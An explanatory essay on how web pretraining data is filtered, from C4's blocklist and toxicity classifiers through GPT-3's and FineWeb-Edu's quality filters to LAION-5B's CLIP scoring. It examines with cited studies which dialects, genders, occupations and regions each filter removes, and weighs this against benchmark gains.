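Much of Common Crawl is menus, error messages, advertising and pornography, so developers clean it before training models on it. In 2019, Google researchers produced a cleaned English version, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), to train a language model called T5. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues introduced both in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

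C4's creators started from the April 2019 crawl and kept only the pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. They deleted lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. They also removed every page containing any word on a *blocklist*. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the corpus at three stages of cleaning.

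| Stage | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages, uncleaned | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| After every rule except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| After the blocklist (C4) | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |

The other cleaning rules removed far more text than the blocklist did, and they may remove some kinds of writing more than others. For example, a page of song lyrics or chat messages without full stops loses most of its lines. Dodge and colleagues compared groups only for the blocklist step, so how the other rules affect different groups is largely unknown.

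### One listed word removes the page

The blocklist came from the image library Shutterstock, which used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* calls the choice of words subjective and gives the test behind it: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That test is sensible for search suggestions, because users can still type a missing word themselves. C4, however, removes every page that contains a listed word. Because "sex" is on the list, the filter removes pages about sex education or sex discrimination. It also keeps racist pages that use none of the listed words.

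The rule is also hard on long pages. If each word has a chance q of being on the list, a page of n words survives with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

C4's blocklist removes any page that contains a listed word, so longer pages are more likely to be removed. If one word in every 10,000 were on the list, and these words were spread randomly, a 400-word page would have a 96% chance of being kept, a 5,000-word page 61% and a 20,000-word page 14%. In practice, listed words cluster on certain pages, but the totals for C4 fit the pattern. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages and 21% of the tokens, so the average removed page had about 1,400 tokens, more than three times as many as the average page kept.

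Requiring several matches would spare many pages that a one-word rule removes. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) searched 5.8 million pages from a 2020 crawl for terms from a hate-speech list. They found at least one term on 17.8% of pages and three or more on 6.4%. They counted only the second group as hate speech because single matches gave too many false positives. After C4, *Fietje*'s developer still used the one-word rule for this Dutch language model (2024), with a list that included "zak", an insult that is also the ordinary word for a bag. In the documentation, the developer acknowledges that the list contains ambiguous words but defends it as a way to get high-quality text.

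### What C4 lost

Dodge and colleagues compared the corpus with and without the blocklist to recover the pages it had removed. They took a random sample of 100,000 of these pages and used a program to sort them into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sampled pages, were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. A page's cluster indicates its subject but not whether it is offensive, so some of the other 69% may well have deserved removal.

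They then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and measured how strongly each went with removal:

PMI = log [ P(term and removal) / (P(term) × P(removal)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if the blocklist removes pages containing a term at the average rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest PMI, above terms for race and ethnicity.

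Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages. In that sample, 22% of the pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. The percentages are rough because the sample is so small, but most of the removed pages seem to have been sexual or offensive. Removing those probably helps a model's within-group accuracy, since a model that has seen "lesbian" mainly in pornography will depict lesbians badly. But the rule also removed ordinary pages about gay people's lives, which a model needs in order to depict them well.

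Dodge and colleagues could not tell who had written each page and considered it ethically questionable to guess an author's identity, so they estimated the page's dialect. They used an existing program trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census figures on race and ethnicity. It gives the probability that a text is in African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or a remaining category, and they assigned each page to the most probable one. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

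The blocklist kept 58% of pages in African American English and 93.8% of those in White-aligned English. This is a large gap for a single rule, but the dialect would have been almost as rare without it. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count in *Data Caricatures* and found African American English on 0.11% of pages without the blocklist and on about 0.07% with it.

The location of the pages also suggests that most of the imbalance came from something other than the blocklist. Dodge and colleagues looked up the host country of 175,000 random pages in the finished corpus and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03% (about 27 pages), though each has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures undercount authors in those countries, because a Lagos newspaper that rents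 a server in Virginia counts as American. But no plausible blocklist effect could account for a gap this large, so the crawl, the choice of servers and the other cleaning rules must explain most of it.

### How well a program recognises a dialect

The accuracy of the 42% removal rate depends on how well the program identified the dialect. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with training in linguistics, to check 1,054 texts that the program had picked out of C4.

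| Program's confidence that a text is African American English | Share in which native speakers found features of the dialect |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The program was usually wrong, especially when it was most confident. Many of the texts it picked were lists of search terms or the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne, which resemble the vocabulary of the tweets it was trained on. The annotators also found Hawaiian Creole, which shares some features with African American English. The program also makes the opposite mistake by counting a Black lawyer's blog in standard English as White-aligned. The 0.07% is therefore not an estimate of the share of C4 written by Black people.

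If lists of rappers and search terms contain more blocklisted words than ordinary writing does, the true removal rate for the dialect is below 42%. But some evidence supports the direction of the finding. Deas and colleagues used a second program to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and all of them were rarer after the blocklist was applied. This check isn't fully independent, because they chose the texts using the first program at a lower threshold.

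Many of the texts that contained features of the dialect were poor examples of it. The annotators thought that 51% of those in C4 were probably not written by native speakers, and some came from companies imitating Black speech in their marketing. They also judged that 24.5% of the texts in C4 reinforced stereotypes, though they agreed little on which ones. The rate was higher without the blocklist, so the list removed some harmful material, but it missed texts whose writers had disguised a listed word with asterisks or a misspelling.

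### Toxicity scores

Many later developers replaced or supplemented word lists with *toxicity classifiers*, programs that learn from comments people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. The classifier scores each text, and the developer removes everything above a threshold. A classifier can take context into account, so it should be able to tell a medical page from an obscene one. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and corpora. The Pile and Dolma, two open corpora, each used a classifier, and RefinedWeb blocked whole websites by address. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text in reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3.

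To see whom the filters affect, Stranisci and Hardmeier took English pages from the August 2024 crawl and matched the people named on them to Wikidata, an open database that records gender and birthplace. This gave about 128,000 mentions in each of five samples. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
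|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| The Pile's classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, a Google classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The figures are the shares of mentions that each filter would remove. The classifiers removed far fewer mentions than Shutterstock's list, but two of them removed mentions of women at two to four times the rate for men. The classifiers also often differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. The Pile's classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's did, so much of what is removed depends on which classifier a developer chooses.

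The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed was pornographic actor, so some of the gap between women and men reflects sexual content that the filters were meant to remove.

Shutterstock's list would have cut women's share of the mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The real effect in C4 was probably larger, because C4 removes the whole page and this calculation removes only the sentence. Even so, most of the imbalance existed before filtering. Some of it comes from the method, which can only find people with a Wikipedia page, most of whom are men.

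Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American English. They chose the texts with the same unreliable dialect program, at a confidence of 80% or more, so the result could partly reflect low scores for lists and lyrics. In a second test, 11 of the 16 filters gave higher scores to transcripts of real conversations in African American English than to song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so few would reach the filters.

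### The 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to transgender people and to regions of the world. The researchers took 102,727 English pages from the same August 2024 crawl, used a program to find people's names, and linked the names to Wikidata for gender and country of birth. They also searched the pages for nationalities and gender terms listed in Wikidata. They then ran four filters on the sentences: Shutterstock's list, the Hatebase slurs, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities.

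| Filter | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's word list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Hatebase | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Only Shutterstock's list flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The slur list flagged transgender mentions less often, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of terms aimed at transgender people. The result therefore supports criticism of lists of sexual words such as Shutterstock's, but not of pretraining filters in general.

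Stranisci and colleagues describe these rates as rates among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they do not mean that Shutterstock's list would remove three quarters of all sentences about transgender people. This restriction can create a gap where none exists. Suppose the list flags 50 of every 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 50 of every 1,000 about cisgender people, and other filters flag a further 15 in the first group and 53 in the second. The list's rate among flagged sentences is then 50/65, or 77%, for transgender people and 50/103, or 49%, for cisgender people. These are almost exactly the reported figures, although the list treats the two groups identically. The restriction can also hide a real gap if sentences about transgender people are more likely to be flagged in the first place.

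The published rates don't quite fit that description either. If every sentence had failed at least one filter, the four rates for a group would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. At least 23% of those sentences must have passed all four filters, so it is unclear what total the percentages are based on.

The earlier study provides a check on the finding for women because it covered all sentences that named people, not just flagged ones. In that study, Shutterstock's list removed Western women at a rate of 4.2% and Western men at 2.3%. Both rates are low, but their ratio of 1.8 is larger than the 1.3 in the 2026 audit, so the direction of the finding is solid. Neither study has comparable figures for transgender people. Dodge and colleagues' result for sexual orientation makes a real gap plausible, but its size is unknown.

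The most extreme figure is for sentences that mentioned Central America. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of them, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues give no sample size beyond their minimum of 50 sentences per region, but there must have been at least 400 for Central America, because the slur list flagged 0.2% of them and one sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to at least 0.3%.

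More seriously, hundreds of sentences can come from a few pages, such as an escort directory that repeats the same nationality in every advertisement. The audit's confidence intervals count each sentence as separate evidence, so they would then be much too narrow. Until someone counts the distinct pages and websites, the 99.3% is weak evidence about how the list affects text about Central Americans in general.

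Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a critic's remark about a Black woman who sang about sex in the 1970s. But the researchers had oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Obvious pornography that every system flags was probably underrepresented, so the share of all flagged text worth keeping is likely lower. The students agreed on 85% of their judgments, but people from the groups concerned might have decided differently.

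A sentence that mentions a group may not have been written by a member of it. A transgender woman's diary, a hostile article about her and a pornographic advertisement can all contain the same term, and the audit counts them equally. If the filters mostly removed the last two, the corpus would mention transgender people less often, but a smaller share of those mentions would be hostile or pornographic. The dialect studies come closer to measuring whose writing a filter removes, but they rely on the unreliable program described above.

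### The case for filtering, and what it costs

Filtering addresses a real problem. Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 4.0% to 6.4% of the pages in their 2020 sample, depending on the detector, and sexual vocabulary on 2.4%. They argue that a model trained on even a small amount of such text may reproduce it when a prompt leads in that direction, which matters most for products that children use. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that filtered data can produce safer and better models with less computing power.

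A crawl can also pick up illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material. Developers have to remove it regardless of the effect on coverage, but that obligation doesn't justify deleting every page with the word "sex". Word lists and toxicity classifiers also miss other kinds of harm. Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard, a program for screening chatbot conversations, on sentences that all four filters had passed. About a third of its warnings concerned private information.

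One drawback of filtering is that it can make models less capable. For example, a model trained on little abusive text has little basis for identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising toxic text and at answering most kinds of question.

Li and colleagues then tested whether toxic training text also makes a model easier to correct. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained each version twice and applied several methods for reducing toxicity. One of these, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text while the model writes. The scores below are for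 ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, where 100 is the most toxic.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The 4chan posts made the untreated model more toxic, but after each treatment it was less toxic than the C4 model given the same treatment. On *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of unfinished texts that tend to draw out toxic continuations, the same held for weak steering and both kinds of further training. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with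 less damage to the model's other abilities.

The experiment weakens the assumption that removing toxic text always makes a model safer. It doesn't show what would have happened if C4's developers had dropped the blocklist, because 4chan posts differ greatly from the medical, legal and gay-related pages the blocklist removed. Li and colleagues also measured abuse but didn't measure how often or how accurately the models depicted each group. Their models were tiny by current standards. The researchers advise developers to find the best proportion of toxic text by experiment.

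Labelling toxic text is an alternative to removing it. Li and colleagues tested a method that puts a sentence before each text saying whether a classifier rated it toxic, so that a user can later request non-toxic text. This cut the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1. Labelling keeps every page in the corpus, so it doesn't lower any group's inclusion probability. But if the classifier wrongly marks ordinary writing by or about a group as toxic, the model learns that label, and a request for non-toxic text could then make the group disappear from the output.

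## From GPT-3 to FineWeb-Edu: selecting pages by predicted quality

A *quality filter* predicts which pages will make good training text and keeps those, whereas word lists and toxicity classifiers pick out pages to remove. Developers first have to decide what counts as good text, and early on OpenAI relied on the judgment of Reddit users.

### WebText and the people who chose it

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of 8 million pages linked from Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. Each link needed a score of at least 3. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) treats the score as a rough sign that other people found the page interesting, "whether educational or funny". OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the guide to an open remake of the collection, adds that OpenAI used links posted up to December 2017 and left out pages in languages other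 than English, as well as Wikipedia, which it already had as a separate dataset.

A score of 3 is easy to reach, so the voting requirement probably excluded fewer pages than the requirement that somebody post the link at all. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal, compared with 19% who were conservative. These figures describe users in general, and the people who post links may be a narrower group.

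OpenAI never released WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues examined an open replica called OpenWebText. 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the pages. The BBC and the *Guardian* were the largest sources, and all of the top ten were British, American or Canadian.

### GPT-3's filter and its random rule

Training GPT-3 required far more text than Reddit's links could supply. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, describes how the company selected pages from Common Crawl. OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish reference text (WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books) from unfiltered crawled pages. The classifier gave each crawled page a score from 0 to 1, which estimated the probability that the page belonged to the reference set.

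Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, write out what an ideal classifier of this kind computes when it has seen equal amounts of both:

score(x) = p_reference(x) / (p_reference(x) + p_crawl(x))

The score measures how much more common a kind of page is in the reference set than in the crawl, not how well written it is. Suppose news makes up 20% of the reference set and 4% of the crawl, while estate agents' pages make up 0.05% of the reference set and 1% of the crawl. A classifier that recognises only the subject gives every news page 0.83 (20/24) and every estate agent's page 0.05 (0.05/1.05), however good or bad the writing is. GPT-3's classifier worked from word counts, so it could detect little besides subject and vocabulary.

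OpenAI then chose pages partly at random instead of setting a fixed cut-off. For every page, the software drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and an occasional large one. It kept the page if

Pareto draw (α = 9) > 1 − score

The textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, so every page would pass. The function OpenAI used, from the software library NumPy, starts at 0, and the chance that a draw exceeds some number x is (1 + x)⁻⁹. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives

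chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 0.7 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% |

The rule is about 140 times as likely to keep a page that scores 0.9 as one that scores 0.1. In the example above, it keeps 25% of the news pages and 0.2% of the estate agents' pages.

Setting α to 9 makes the rule strict. OpenAI chose this value to match the scores that the classifier gave to WebText, while still letting in some unusual pages. *The Pile* (2021) copied the rule with its own classifier and reported that it would keep 59% of pages at α = 1, 24% at α = 3 and 6% at α = 9. It used α = 3 because that left the amount of text its developers needed.

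For this one step, OpenAI knew each page's probability of being kept, so it could have weighted the surviving pages to restore the crawl's proportions (a page that scores 0.1 would count about 320 times). But that would undo the filtering, and it would not correct for pages that the crawler had missed.

OpenAI also weighted its sources unequally during training. An enlarged version of WebText made up 4% of the tokens in the corpus but 22% of the text that GPT-3 trained on. The model saw this text 2.9 times on average, and the filtered crawl 0.44 times. Pages that Reddit users had linked to were therefore used more than six times as often as pages that the filter had kept for resembling them.

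### School newspapers

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description, with open substitutes for WebText and the books. They ran it on 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers cover similar topics everywhere, and a school's address links it to census data about the area. The sample isn't random, because all the schools used the same website template.

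The researchers then compared the average scores of 968 schools, holding other characteristics constant. Counting a score from 0 to 100, each of these differences went with about one extra point:

- an urban share of the county's population that was 14 percentage points higher
- a share of adults with a degree that was 17 percentage points higher
- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

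These small effects add up. Suppose one school has 2,000 pupils and is in a wholly urban county where homes cost $800,000 and 60% of adults have degrees. Another has 250 pupils and is in a county that is 80% rural, where homes cost $100,000 and 15% of adults have degrees. By these estimates, the first school's articles should score about 13 points higher. GPT-3's rule then increases the relative gap. If a typical article from the first school scores 0.37 and one from the second scores 0.24, their chances of being kept are 1.2% and 0.6%.

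Those are two extreme schools, and the measured characteristics explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The comparison also ignored what pupils wrote about. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles, Gururangan and colleagues found that the subject mattered much more than any feature of the area. Articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. Some of the urban advantage may therefore come from city pupils writing more about national politics. Even then, the corpus would still contain fewer articles from rural schools.

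The scores also had little to do with other measures of quality. Articles from unreliable news outlets scored as high as articles from reliable ones. The researchers scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The essay question predicted the score far better than the examiners' mark did. Essays on one question, whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, scored 67 points higher than essays on the baseline question. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction.

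### What happens to home inspectors

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the narrow genre of school newspapers to websites in general, using what site owners say about themselves. They found 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl with an "about" page and used programs to extract the owner's occupation and country where the page gave them. They then ran ten filters on one other page chosen at random from each site: five quality filters that compare a page with reference text, one set of rules about things like length and repetition, and four language detectors.

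They simulated a strict filter, which keeps only the top-scoring 10% of pages, and a lenient one, which removes only the bottom 10%. If occupation made no difference, every figure in this table would be about 10%.

| Reference text for the classifier | Often kept by the strict filter | Often removed by the lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books (GPT-3's mix) | correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
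| Reddit-linked pages | game developers 43%, game designers 39% | home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
| Wikipedia | sopranos 33%, conductors 32% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

The highest-scoring occupations reflect the reference text, since Reddit's users like video games and Wikipedia has many articles about classical musicians. Home inspectors score low in all four rows, presumably because few people write encyclopedia articles or post links about home inspections. Pages that used more of an occupation's specific vocabulary usually scored higher if the classifier already scored that occupation highly. For the lowest-scoring occupations, the extra vocabulary made no difference or lowered the score further. This follows from the formula for the score, in which a word raises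 the score only if it is more common in the reference text than in the crawl.

Lucy and colleagues found that pages by people in less prestigious jobs scored slightly lower. They found no significant link between a country's scores and its economic output. This doesn't necessarily contradict the school results, because a comparison between countries can miss differences within one, and all the pages in this study had already passed an English detector. Individuals scored higher than organisations under nearly every filter, even when both wrote about the same subject. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

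The language detectors produced the clearest geographical gaps. CLD2, for example, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some detectors mistook English text containing foreign names for another language. Detectors also removed pages that did mix languages. If a company in Taipei publishes its catalogue in English and Chinese on one page, a detector can remove both versions from an English corpus. For the quality classifiers, a page's subject usually mattered more than its region.

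### Filters built with language models

Newer filters use language models to define good text. For example, in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of filtering a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They trained models on the results with a fixed recipe, so that only the data differed. The best filter was a simple word-based classifier. Its examples of good text came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people answer questions in plain language, and OpenHermes 2.5, a large collection of machine-generated instructions and answers for training chatbots. They kept the top-scoring 10% of the pages that had survived earlier cleaning, which left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

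FineWeb-Edu uses a language model to judge pages. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the developers asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge, because otherwise it might favour highly technical pages such as summaries of research papers. Having Llama 3 read all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the larger corpus, would have cost too much, so the developers trained a small program to imitate its ratings and kept every page that the program scored 3 or higher.

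This left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens instead, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The small program agreed fairly well with Llama 3, but the developers treated Llama 3's ratings as correct, so this agreement doesn't show whether teachers would have given the same ratings. FineWeb-Edu is still in use, for instance in the training data for *EngGPT2* (2026).

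Both of these filters use a fixed cut-off, so they exclude every page that scores below it, and no weighting of the remaining pages can restore what those pages contained. Under GPT-3's rule, even a page that scored 0 had a 1 in 512 chance of being included, so a very large crawl would still contribute some pages of every kind.

### Whom the newer filters favour

The FineWeb developers checked how their educational filter changed the mix of subjects by grouping 50,000 pages each from the filtered and unfiltered versions. The share of pages about education, history and politics grew the most. The shares for business, finance, law, entertainment and travel fell, as did the share for real estate, which had already fared poorly under the older filters.

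In their 2025 audit, Deas and colleagues searched FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu for African American English. Their program found it in 0.03% of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, or about 16,000 out of 1.8 billion. The share in DCLM was 0.01%. The program often mistakes lists of rappers' names for the dialect, so some of the thirtyfold drop may come from filtering out such lists, which have little educational value.

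The FineWeb developers ran a separate test that avoids this problem because it doesn't involve finding dialect on web pages. They trained models on each version and measured how well they predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu models were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code. They were worse at predicting tweets in African American English, but also text from Reddit and 4chan. The filter therefore seems to make models less familiar with informal writing of all kinds, and the test can't show whether the effect is larger for the dialect than for other informal English.

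Three of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested, however, were not more likely to remove African American English, and two of those used Wikipedia as reference text. Lucy and colleagues had found that a Wikipedia-based classifier keeps many pages about music. If the dialect program mostly picked out pages about rappers, the Wikipedia filters may have kept them because of their subject, and the result would be little evidence of how the filters treat the dialect.

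There is less evidence on gender. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality classifier on 50,000 pages assumed to be good and 50,000 random ones. It removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, the reverse of what they had found for two toxicity classifiers. A developer who runs both kinds of filter can't predict the combined effect from either one alone. The quality filters also left most of the harmful text in place, so they can't replace a toxicity filter.

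### Better models, on tests of a certain kind

The developers argue that these filters produce better models for the same amount of computing. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on DCLM. It answered 64% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but its training took 6.6 times as much computing. The two models' average scores were also about the same across 53 tests, which included common-sense reasoning as well as exam questions. Changing only the filtering model could raise a model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%.

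For FineWeb-Edu, the developers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on the same number of tokens from each version. Educational filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37%, or from 8 to 12 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%. These are large gains for a change to the data alone, and they may also benefit people whose pages the filter discards. For example, a model that reasons better could give a home inspector better answers even though it has read fewer pages by home inspectors.

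The objection is that the tests reward the same kind of text that the filters select. Llama 3 picked pages that would help teach schoolchildren, and ARC is a set of questions for schoolchildren. Deas and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American English, so leaving it out of the training data would not lower a model's score. The FineWeb developers concede that they tested only on academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

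Experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues support the objection. They trained small models on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus, using several different reference sets, including the pair behind DCLM. Scores on ARC's easier questions generally rose as the selection became stricter. The models' predictions of the reference text improved at first, then got worse, and with two of the reference sets the strictest selections gave worse predictions than no filtering. If the classifiers worked by finding text like the reference set, these predictions should have kept improving. They did so only with the classifier that used the ARC questions themselves as reference text, which also produced the best ARC scores.

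They also tested whether the scores measure quality more generally. If one set of text is better for learning, a model trained on it should beat a model trained on worse text even at predicting the worse text. This mostly held when the researchers made the worse text by shuffling the words in some documents, but it did not generally hold for pages that a quality classifier had ranked low. They conclude that the classifier's ranking mostly reflects similarity of style or subject, and that this kind of filtering is only a way to fit a model to its tests. Kim and colleagues' experiment with DCLM also suggests this.

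The gains are still real. Nait Saada and colleagues also found that much of the benefit comes from removing bad pages. In one experiment, they took the top 20% of a crawl as a new reference set, filtered the crawl again and kept 1%. A model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%, although both had enough text. Hardly anyone wants a model to learn from garbled pages and lists of keywords, whatever the target population.

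The objection is stronger against very strict filters, which discard a lot of readable text along with the junk. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) started from *The Pile*'s version of the GPT-3 rule and compared models trained on equal amounts of text filtered at six levels of strictness. According to Gururangan and colleagues, aggressive filtering lowered the models' performance on the test tasks. Strict filtering also does more harm when there is less text to begin with. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), keeping only the top 10% of Arabic pages left so little text that the researchers had to repeat it ten times to train a model with 1 billion parameters.

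The benchmark results therefore justify filtering, but not any particular threshold for a model that has to serve the general public. None of these studies measured how often a filtered model mentions rural teenagers or home inspectors, or how accurately it describes them. The FineWeb developers chose a threshold of 3 by weighing scores on knowledge tests against scores on other benchmarks. A developer who also cared about coverage could start from the version with a threshold of 2, which contains four times as much text, and measure how much of the gain on exam questions remains.

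## LAION and Stable Diffusion: captioned images from the web

An image generator learns from pictures paired with captions, so a picture usually needs a caption to enter the training data. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes an open collection of 5.85 billion such pairs. LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled it because OpenAI and Google kept theirs private. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained early versions of the model on parts of it. Because both the collection and the model were public, researchers could compare the training images with the model's output, which they cannot do for most commercial image generators.

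### How a picture gets into LAION-5B

LAION's software searched the code of web pages in Common Crawl for images with *alt-text*, a description that website owners can attach to a picture. Screen readers read alt-text aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index images. LAION downloaded the pictures and discarded any with alt-text shorter than five characters or a file smaller than 5 kilobytes.

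LAION included only images that had alt-text. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Agnew and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages, in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text and 10.9% of those with it had something useless, such as the word "blank". Shops and stock-photo agencies have much more reason to describe their pictures carefully than someone who posts family photographs on a blog, because the descriptions bring in customers from search engines.

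About 50 billion pairs remained, and many of the captions had little to do with the pictures. LAION therefore scored the pairs with CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pictures with English text. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers x and a caption into a list y of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

CLIP converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers. Their cosine similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION kept pairs with English captions that scored at least 0.28. For captions in other languages, it used a multilingual version of CLIP and kept pairs that scored at least 0.26. This filtering removed around 90% of the pairs.

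A low score can mean that the caption is wrong or that CLIP doesn't recognise what is in the picture. If the 400 million pictures OpenAI used to train CLIP included few Ethiopian coffee ceremonies, an accurate caption for one may score no better than a careless caption for a wedding in Ohio. Gaps in that training set, which OpenAI never released, can therefore reappear in every collection that developers filter with CLIP.

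In LAION-5B, 40% of the captions are in English and 39% are in other languages. The rest are mostly short texts, such as product and place names, whose language the software couldn't determine. Stable Diffusion's developers narrowed the collection further by using the English part (2.32 billion pairs), a set of 170 million high-resolution images, and a set of 120 million images that a small program built on CLIP had picked out as attractive. This last set is about 2% the size of LAION-5B.

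Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the collection in products without careful checks. LAION withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it, and later released a cleaned version called Re-LAION.

### What the CLIP filter removes

To see whom the filter affects, Hong and colleagues examined DataComp, the image project that preceded the text corpus DCLM. DataComp's creators published their pool of pairs both before and after CLIP filtering. The researchers scored 12.8 million pairs from the unfiltered pool with CLIP and kept the top 30%, as DataComp had. They then compared the share of pairs kept from different groups.

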